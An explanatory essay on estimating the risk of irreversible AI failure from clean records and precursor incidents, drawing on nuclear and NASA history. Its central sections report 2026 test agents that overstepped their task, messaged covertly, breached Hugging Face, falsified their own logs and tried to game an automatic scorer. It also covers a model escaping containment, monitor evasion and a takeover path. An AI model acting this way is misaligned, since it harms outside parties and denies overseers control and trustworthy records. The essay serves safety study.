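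Developers often change their systems, and even a small repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system, and no way to gain confidence in the repaired version except to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. They also note that engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. A new AI model usually differs from the previous one by much more than a repair, so a strict statistician might restart the count of failure-free operation with each release.

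An old model's record is still relevant if the new model resembles it, so discarding that record would waste some evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of a clean record carries over when conditions change. In their example, a self-driving car has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and is about to drive there in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one, partly because 9% of its situations are hazardous, compared with 14% before.

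Even so, 1,000 clean winter situations can replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has also handled 200 summer situations safely, the winter record raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Much more winter driving would add little. This is a favourable case, since the car stays the same and its surroundings probably get easier. AI developers tend to change the model and give it harder work at the same time. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for later research.

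A model's reliability can also vary without any change to the model. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system may be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. A chatbot's record in helping students with essays is weak evidence about how it will behave when a company lets it run a computer network.

Wider use of the same software adds trials to its record, but it also increases the number of copies that can fail together, because they share the same faults. On 31 December 2008, thousands of Microsoft's Zune music players froze because their clock software couldn't handle the 366th day of a leap year. The model had gone on sale in 2006, so none of the players had been through such a day before. Their combined record would have included many millions of days without failure, but none of those days could have revealed this fault.

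The same thing happens whenever a failure needs a particular opportunity. Suppose people have used an AI model a million times, but only 20 uses gave it enough access to other computers to copy itself and escape. If it never tried, the record contains only 20 relevant trials, and the 95% upper bound on the chance of an escape attempt is about 14% per opportunity, not three in a million. The other uses could still be good evidence about how often the model gives wrong answers. If the model was deliberately behaving well until it could succeed, even the 20 trials would be uninformative unless they had offered a real chance of success.

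People also need to know what happened in each trial. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger, and some logs don't distinguish between the two. They show that assessors using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

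If a monitor makes a self-driving car brake and no crash follows, the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise, usually in a simulation. An AI company has the same problem when its monitor blocks a suspicious action. If the company counts every blocked action as a safety success, its record will look clean however often the model attempts something dangerous.

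### Records that only survivors can keep

A clean record can also mislead because a catastrophe that left no survivors would leave no one to record it. This problem weakened part of the collider's safety argument. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. Their examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcano eruptions and explosions of nearby stars.

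An invented example shows how the bias works. Over some period, large asteroids hit half of 100 Earth-like planets, and nine out of ten of those impacts prevent intelligent life from ever appearing. Observers live on the 50 planets that escaped and on five that were hit. If they each examine their own planet's past, only five out of 55, or 9%, will find evidence of a large impact, although the true rate was 50%. They could partly correct this by studying the craters on a lifeless moon, which would be there whether or not observers had appeared.

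Critics object that survivors should also count their own existence as evidence, and that the shadow disappears when they do. Suppose observers don't know whether asteroids hit half of all planets or only 1%. If the rate is 50%, 55 planets in every 100 have observers. If it is 1%, about 99 do, so being alive is itself a reason to favour the lower rate. An observer who takes this into account and finds no sign of an impact should favour the lower rate by 99 to 50, or about two to one. An outsider who picked a planet at random and found that nothing had hit it would reach the same conclusion.

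Defenders of the shadow answer that nobody could have observed their own absence, so the fact that observers exist isn't evidence for either rate. On their view, observers should compare only how often people like them would find a clean record under each rate, which is 91% of the time if the rate is 50% and 99.9% of the time if it is 1%. A clean record then favours the lower rate by only about 1.1 to one, which is almost no evidence.

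The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports the critics. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but it would be odd to conclude that his survival needs no explanation, and he would have good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Defenders can reply that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have estimated his chances, whereas nobody was around before the ancient asteroid impacts to do the same.

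This dispute matters most for natural dangers. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule of three would put the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below about one in 100,000. That bound is unreliable if the defenders are right, but good evidence if the critics are. Even then, it applies only to natural causes, because nobody was building AI for nearly all of that time.

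For AI, the critics have the better case. People already existed when the first chatbots appeared, which puts them in much the same position as Leslie's prisoner, so they can count the years since then as ordinary evidence. But there have been only about four such years, and for most of them people used models much weaker than those developers are training now.

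## Whether minor incidents give warning of an irreversible one

Four years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence about the chance of one, but there have been many smaller failures in that time. AI agents have got out of test environments and broken into another company's computers. If a catastrophe would begin with events like these, people can learn about its likelihood before one happens by counting how often the early steps occur and estimating how often the remaining steps would follow. American nuclear regulators have used this method since 1979.

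### Splitting an accident into steps

The Reactor Safety Study, the first probabilistic risk analysis of commercial nuclear power, came out in 1975. In 1978, a committee that had reviewed it recommended making more use of what went wrong at plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) followed this advice in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*). The programme examines events at nuclear plants and estimates how close they came to damaging a reactor's core.

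The analysts start with something that could begin an accident, such as the loss of outside electricity. They draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. They estimate how often a safeguard fails by dividing its failures by the number of times plants tested or needed it. Multiplying the rates along one path gives the chance of that accident. The analysts also allow for the chance that operators will fix something in time.

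In a hypothetical example, people have used a system with three safeguards 10,000 times without a serious accident. The first safeguard failed 100 times. The second failed in four of those cases, and the third worked in all four.

The first safeguard's failure rate is therefore about 1% and the second's about 4%. The third has had only four trials, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 53%, the same as for four years without a catastrophe. The upper bound for the whole accident is

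0.01 × 0.04 × 0.53, or about 2 in 10,000.

The rule of three, applied to the 10,000 clean uses alone, gives 3 in 10,000. The extra information therefore lowers the bound by only about a third, and even that overstates the improvement, because the calculation treats the first two rates as exact. If the second safeguard really fails 6% of the time, it would still have had more than a one in four chance of failing four times or fewer in 100, and the bound would be slightly above 3 in 10,000.

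People in this example know a lot about the first safeguard but very little about the third, so they can test the third separately. If it works 300 times in a row, the upper bound on its failure rate drops to 1%, and the bound for the whole accident drops to about 4 in a million. Reaching that figure through ordinary use would take 750,000 uses without an accident. The bound from testing holds only if the tests resemble the emergencies in which the first two safeguards have already failed. For example, a fire that destroyed those two might also destroy the third.

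### What the nuclear programme found

For the programme's first report, which covered 1969 to 1979, reviewers examined about 19,400 reports from nuclear plants and identified 169 precursors. They estimated that severe core damage would happen 2.3 times per 1,000 reactor-years, or about once every 430 years of reactor operation. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and extra protection, but he warns against reading an overall trend into the programme's reports because its models and selection rules changed so much.

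NRC estimates the probability that each event would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally classes an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the automatic shutdown failed and staff shut down the reactor by hand about three seconds later. NRC put the probability of core damage at five in a thousand. At Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, analysts combined several faults discovered on different dates, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, a screen that debris might have clogged and pumps that might not have worked properly. They put the probability of core damage from the combined faults at six in a thousand.

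The NRC lists 16 significant precursors from 1980 onwards, and none of them led to core damage. Their estimated probabilities of core damage add up to only about 0.06, so no accident was the expected outcome, and its absence doesn't show that the precursors were false alarms. Nor does it prove that the estimates are right. If every one of them was ten times too low, there would still have been about a 55% chance of no accident.

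Most of the danger comes from a few events. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors at US nuclear plants between 2015 and 2024, two of which accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have reduced the total by only about a sixth. The longer record is similarly uneven. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* lists 26 events between 1969 and 2005 with a chance of core damage above one in a thousand, but only three above one in ten, including the fire at Browns Ferry. A company that reports fewer incidents each year may therefore have become hardly any safer.

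Most things that go wrong at a nuclear plant aren't steps towards core damage. In 2024 the NRC dropped 141 of 165 event reports in its first screening. To screen AI incidents in the same way, people would need to know which ones are steps towards an irreversible failure. A chatbot inventing a legal case does harm, but it is probably weak evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control.

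The nuclear programme also has unusually good information. American plants must by law report failures of safety functions, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, inspectors found one of the ten precursors in 2024 without an event report from the plant. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors but could not assess another 53 potentially significant events, because they found analysis impractical or had too little information.

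### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented AI incident to compare with this method. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use in a more restricted form.

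The timeline comes from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access |
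| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software store | An alarm led responders to the cyber test, but on-call staff advised that it didn't have to stop |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store, then built a new message board after repairs had wiped out the old one | Responders repaired the store, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face users' login details and broke into its servers | Nobody connected the agents with the attack |
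| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alarm started an investigation that uncovered the attack |

Three outside researchers investigated, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. In less than a week, the agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

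The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded some internal data and four private collections of code. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or its customers' data. The break-in was serious, but both companies could investigate it and repair the damage.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached its data. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details the agents had found, and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

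On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI found out what they had been doing for weeks. The same day, it published its defence of iterative deployment, the account of how closely it had watched a different, long-running model. The attack doesn't refute that defence, because the attack came from a test and the defence was about limited use inside the company.

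The first account of the agents' motives was also incomplete. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues later found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had found the answers in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' results.

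Anthropic and Google also disclosed breaches during their own tests in 2026, so OpenAI wasn't the only developer with this problem.

### Why nobody can put a number on it

Before the agents attacked Hugging Face, they had exchanged messages without permission, then reached the internet, then taken over an internal system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of this escalation and failed to act on them.

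It is much harder to say how close the attack came to an irreversible failure, because there is no agreed event tree for one. In one path that some people have suggested, agents set up a hidden base inside an AI company and disable the systems that might find it. They then bring newer models into the group and gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work to AI. By then, governments and armies may also depend on the same AI systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some of the abilities needed for the first step.

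People who find this path plausible have described the attack as more than halfway from ordinary cheating to a takeover. Others ask how the last steps would work, since they doubt that AI systems will soon have robots, weapons or factories to replace the people they depend on. Precursor analysis would measure the remaining distance by the chance that all the remaining safeguards fail, which can't be worked out by counting the steps already taken. In the invented example, four uses got past two of the three safeguards, but the third might have failed half the time or almost never.

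The number of agents can also mislead someone estimating how often such attacks begin. The 700 attackers learned from one another, gave each other orders and shared tools, so for this purpose the attack is closer to one event than to 700. But if an agent's reluctance to do something forbidden counts as a safeguard, it failed more than nine times in ten. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their task.

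The investigation did identify conditions that made the attack more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Knowing these conditions helps OpenAI decide what to change, just as it helps nuclear operators to know that many precursors to nuclear accidents begin with a loss of outside electricity. OpenAI could give agents a proper way to abandon an impossible task, then see whether fewer of them tried to get out.

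AI investigators have to worry that the system they are studying will alter the records, a problem nuclear analysts don't have with a valve. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and at least 96 records, about 7%, contained entries the agents had falsified. These falsifications were small, obvious trials of a technique, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better ones.

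The three investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, because there was far too much for them to read themselves. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators found many errors in its work and often thought it too sympathetic to the agents it was describing. They saw no sign that it was lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

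### Two readings of the same incidents

OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", which suggests that serious failures follow smaller, visible ones of the same kind. Boaz Barak argues that failures would grow over time rather than arrive all at once, which supports this view. If this is right, a developer that investigates each incident honestly should get several warnings before anything irreversible happens.

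On the other reading, people learn about an incident only because a system failed to hide what it was doing or failed to finish it. A system that can hide its actions and complete them leaves no incident to report until it is too late. The attack on Hugging Face would then be a good warning about clumsy agents but not about skilful ones.

Whether minor incidents give warning of an irreversible one may depend on the kind of failure. An AI system that causes an accident through incompetence has no reason to hide its earlier mistakes, so people can probably treat those mistakes as warnings, much as nuclear analysts treat a faulty pump. A failure might have no visible precursors if the system was waiting for an opportunity to cause it, or if people lost control gradually in the way John Wentworth described.

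For systems that might conceal something, the two readings lead to different predictions.

| What people can observe | If visible failures come first | If incidents reveal only careless or unsuccessful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in successive models | They become more serious by fairly small steps | They become rarer or milder, even if the models try just as often |
| What better monitors find in old records | More incidents of familiar kinds and similar severity | Worse incidents that earlier monitors had missed |
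| How people discover incidents | Mostly through planned monitoring, and soon | Often through victims or by chance, and late |
| Behaviour when a model has good reason to think nobody is watching | About the same as usual | Noticeably worse |

The events of 2026 fit the first reading fairly well in that the agents' behaviour became more serious in steps. People at OpenAI had seen unauthorised messages and internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. But this escalation, like the near misses before the Concorde crash, is easier to see in hindsight, and OpenAI would still have to count how often agents left such messages and nothing worse followed.

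OpenAI has done part of this work by rechecking old training records with better monitors. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, as had attempts to probe the systems around it. This looks like more of the same behaviour, as the first reading predicts. But OpenAI had improved the monitors specifically to find behaviour like that in the attack, such as the use of message boards. They will mostly find that kind of behaviour, so the results are weak evidence that nothing else was there.

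The way OpenAI discovered the attack gives some support to the second reading. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. The alarm that led OpenAI to discover its role on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which the company says had no part in the attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found traces of OpenAI's software store.

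The falsified records are harder to interpret. OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and neither found much sign that the agents were trying to fool people. They seem to disagree about whether the agents succeeded in altering records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, while Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the records OpenAI gave them, though the two accounts may be about different logs.

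Supporters of the first reading can point out that the agents' attempts at concealment were clumsy and that people saw them. If concealment improves gradually, there should be more half-successful attempts to study before any system becomes good at it. Supporters of the second reading can reply that the agents discussed their plans in written reasoning that people could read, and that a group that wanted to deceive people would behave differently. Both answers are reasonable, so the attack alone isn't enough evidence to choose between the two readings.

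Each side could also explain away almost anything that happens next. One could call every quiet year a sign of progress, and the other could say that every system caught misbehaving was merely careless. Both need to look for evidence that doesn't depend on which incidents come to light.

### Finding out what the monitors miss

A fall in detected incidents could mean that models are behaving better or that they are hiding more. Suppose a company's monitors catch 90% of careless attempts to break the rules and 10% of careful ones. If an early model makes 90 careless attempts and 10 careful ones, the monitors will catch 82. If a later model makes 10 careless attempts and 90 careful ones, they will catch 18. The company would see incidents drop by more than three-quarters, although the later model tried to break the rules as often as the early one.

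The company can check this by having people, or a model acting on their instructions, make careful attempts to hide forbidden actions among ordinary ones. If the monitors caught only five of 50 attempts, a month without recorded incidents would mean very little. Catching 45 would give the company better grounds for trusting the incident record. But the attempts would have to be about as skilful as anything the model might try, which gets harder to arrange as models become more capable than the people who test them.

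Two monitors that work in different ways can also be used to estimate roughly how many incidents both missed, much as biologists estimate fish populations. Suppose one reads a model's reasoning and finds 40 incidents, the other watches the model's network connections and finds 30, and 20 of the incidents are the same. The first monitor caught 20 of the second one's 30, or two-thirds. If its 40 incidents are also two-thirds of the total, there were about 60. The monitors found 50 between them, so both missed about ten.

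The estimate assumes that an incident hidden from one monitor is no harder for the other to find. A skilful agent would hide from both, so the true number of missed incidents could be higher. But if the estimate grew with each new model, that would favour the second reading, even without a serious failure.

Developers could also record how long each incident went on before anyone understood it. In this case, a team noticed some of the behaviour about two weeks after the first note, but OpenAI didn't connect it with an attack on another company until 20 July, nearly ten weeks after the note. One case can't show a trend, but if later incidents took longer to discover despite better monitoring, people would have less reason to expect a warning in time.

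Knowing what the agents would have done with a better opportunity would help most. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether agents that misbehave would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. The terms of the July investigation didn't cover this or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI found in early experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its previous level. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but it doesn't show how far the agents would have gone in the setting where they did attack.

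Testers could try to find out by putting copies of the same agents in a sealed imitation of the original setting and giving them chances to do something worse, such as hiding from human investigators or preventing a shutdown. If the agents cheated the scorer but went no further, and hadn't recognised the imitation, this would be some evidence that such cheating usually doesn't lead to anything worse. If they did go further, people would know which safeguard to strengthen next. But running the agents again would also be dangerous. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped using the research model and locked its weights away, so the outside investigators could read what it had written but couldn't question it.

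## Whether organisations learn from their incidents

People at OpenAI noticed forbidden messages between agents more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests continued. A warning sign helps only if somebody recognises it, tells the people who can act on it, and keeps the correction in place afterwards. NASA and the American nuclear industry, which had far longer records than any AI company, between them failed at all three of these steps.

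### Learning from one event or none

Organisations often have to learn from an event that happened only once or almost happened. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. An organisation can study the event in more detail, by asking people in different positions what they saw and by examining each decision along the way as well as the final result. It can also learn from accidents that didn't happen, by studying near misses, such as two aircraft nearly colliding, and by working through imagined accidents.

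Both methods can lead to mistakes. Fifty witnesses can describe a crash in great detail, but their accounts are still evidence about only one crash. Imagined accidents are even easier to misuse, because people tend to imagine what they already believe. A near collision is also ambiguous. It shows that two aircraft can end up on a collision course, and that pilots can avoid each other in time. As March and colleagues pointed out, it isn't clear which lesson an airline should draw.

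They also saw a conflict between agreeing on what happened and getting it right. People in an organisation need a shared explanation before they can act together, but the one they agree on may be wrong. Samsung, for example, blamed a single battery supplier for fires in its phones and sent out replacements that also caught fire.

### Why a lucky escape can make people bolder

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented failure. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. A manager who is rated highly after a near miss has little reason to investigate why the project nearly failed.

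In a second set of experiments, people had to decide whether to drive a rover across Mars when a storm might damage it. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this to near misses making the danger feel smaller, regardless of the calculated odds.

Becoming a little bolder is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the chance of damage on each drive is either 20% or 40%, with both equally likely. After three safe drives, the lower figure has about a 70% chance of being right, and the average risk falls from 30% to 26%. But if good data already put the risk at 40%, three safe drives should hardly change that estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this sort of updating as an alternative explanation for their results.

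The participants in these experiments were not risking a real rover, and they made their choices without colleagues to argue with. The experiments are therefore better evidence of a common habit of thought than of how a large engineering organisation behaves.

The wording of a report can also affect whether an organisation learns from an incident. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People tended to be more careful after a near miss if it seemed like a disaster that almost happened, but complacent if it seemed like one that didn't happen. A company could describe the same event as "no customer data lost" or "one password away from losing customer data", but the second report is more likely to get something fixed.

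### How damage to Challenger's seals became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and the designers hadn't expected hot gas to touch either one.

Engineers had evidence of the problem before the shuttle flew. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a 1977 test showed that pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, said it was unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. He wrote two memos that his superior signed, and the commission could find no reply to either. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring, but nobody reported this at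 the top-level review before the next flight.

In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work, so a single failure could kill the crew. This broke the programme's own rules, but NASA approved an exception less than a week before the next launch.

After two more joints were damaged in February 1984, the contractor, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA concluded in its problem report that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", although the margin was only about 5%. NASA headquarters asked for a formal review that spring. The final answer came more than a year later, and the shuttle kept flying in the meantime.

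One of the safety checks was probably making the damage to the seals worse. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joints, and NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch. The air seems to have opened holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas concentrate on one part of a sealing ring. Only one of the first nine flights had ring damage in the joints between the rocket's main segments, but more than half of the flights after the pressure increase did.

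In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised the argument that a risk was safe because earlier flights had survived it. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, officials claimed a safety factor of three because a ring on an earlier flight had worn away only a third as much as it took to make one fail in a test. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to wear away at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

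Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the *Challenger* accident. At the engineers' rate, there was a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row, so the record was little evidence for the managers' figure. The damaged O-rings were much better evidence of the risk, because they showed that the boosters weren't working as designed.

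The temperature on launch day made the earlier record even less useful. The joints were at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit, and the coldest on any earlier flight had been at 53. A table from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows ring damage or signs of heat on all four flights with joints below 65 degrees. But it shows the same for eight of the 11 warmer flights that used the higher test pressure, so counting flights couldn't settle whether cold was dangerous. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53 degrees, but their managers overruled them. The commission found that the people who made the final decision didn't know about this advice or the recent history of ring damage.

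### Why NASA made a similar mistake again

Feynman compared NASA's reliance on past flights to Russian roulette. The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded instead that "No one was playing ‘Russian roulette’", because engineering analysis and later successes had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

In *System Effects*, Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Something unexpected happens, people analyse it and decide they can accept it, and the next success seems to prove them right. When a shuttle flight with less damage followed one with more, engineers thought they had solved the problem. When damage became frequent, they took the regular pattern as a sign that they understood it. Every mission had faults, so the damage didn't stand out then as it does now.

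This explanation is more worrying than recklessness, because it is harder for a company to dismiss everyone who finds a familiar problem normal than to dismiss reckless managers. It also makes Feynman's criticism more useful, because he gave people a question they can ask without accusing anyone: was the design supposed to do this?

Vaughan also described "structural secrecy". Nearly everyone at NASA knew the rings were being damaged, but senior officials relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was. Safety staff depended on the programme for money and authority. Several layers of review therefore added less protection than they seemed to, because each used much the same analysis as the one below.

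NASA made many changes after the accident. It recorded all faults so that people could track them, let engineers take part in every level of review, and transferred or retired the managers responsible. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, *Columbia*, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and NASA had again begun to accept this.

Vaughan, who worked on the *Columbia* investigation, gives several reasons why the earlier lesson didn't last. NASA created a new safety office but didn't give it the direct authority the commission wanted. Safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the activities they were checking. Later decisions by the White House and Congress undermined some improvements. NASA had corrected the booster joint and many of its procedures, but people were still under pressure to launch on time with too little money.

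### A lesson that didn't reach Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 when a valve opened to relieve pressure and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but one gauge made the system look too full, so the operators cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor's core overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the water running.

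Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced almost the same situation in September 1977. Their reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The same kind of valve stuck open, the reading on the same gauge rose while pressure fell, and they too interfered with the emergency water. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, somebody closed a second valve after about 20 minutes, and there was no serious harm.

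Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged fuel. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, analysed the problem independently and sent his work to both organisations. Still, no one told the other plants what their operators should do.

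Engineers write many memos about things that never cause an accident, so these warnings probably stood out less at the time. The number of warnings was also a problem during the Three Mile Island accident itself, when more than 100 alarms went off early on and the unimportant ones couldn't be silenced. But the valves had stuck open nine times at the manufacturer's plants before the accident, and the manufacturer hadn't told its customers. The Reactor Safety Study had also shown that small leaks like this one were much more likely than the large ones the NRC concentrated on, and by its figures the industry should already have expected such an accident.

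Before the Three Mile Island accident, unlike at NASA, some people had diagnosed the problem correctly and had not come to accept the danger, but their explanation never reached the operators. The industry got another chance to learn because nearly all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant. If the accident had been irreversible, the earlier incident at Davis-Besse would have been its last chance to learn.

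### What AI incident databases can show

Like the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies on the press. It uses software to find news stories and group those about the same event. Developers can use both sources to learn what kinds of failure have already happened and test for them. Both are much less useful for working out how often failures happen.

Newspapers choose stories that are new, surprising or about well-known companies. Suppose AI systems caused 1,000 incidents a year for two years, and journalists covered 5% in the first year and 10% in the second. A database built from their stories would record 50 cases in the first year and 100 in the second, without any change in how the systems behaved. Routine failures can also disappear from the news once readers are used to them, and the database would then record fewer cases even if just as many occurred.

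Nobody publishes a full count of AI agent use, either. If reported incidents doubled while use grew fourfold, the number of reported incidents per use would have halved. The NRC can calculate accidents per reactor-year because it knows how long every reactor has run. For AI, the useful count would be even harder to get than total use, because it should include only uses in which an agent could have done harm.

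Many incidents never become public. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It has been reviewing its models' activity since the attack on Hugging Face. A database that relied on the news could not have included events that OpenAI hadn't yet found or disclosed. These problems don't cancel out predictably, so a rise or fall in recorded incidents is weak evidence about whether AI is becoming safer.

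### What developers have to report

Governments have started to require reports, but each law covers only some events.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
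| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state government | 72 hours |

The EU makes its deadline more precise in a voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs it agrees to send a first report within two days if its model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days of a death, and within 15 days of other serious harm.

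California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen models or loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It's unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would count, because nobody was hurt and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Yet an engineer would want a report of that attack more than reports of many accidents that injured someone.

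A reporting deadline that starts on discovery doesn't speed up discovery. A report to one government office also isn't enough, as the NRC's handling of Davis-Besse shows. Somebody still has to work out what other developers should change and tell them.

### How OpenAI responded to its incidents

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. It attributed this to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. It promised to make its research systems more secure, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI said it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

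On 20 September another research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

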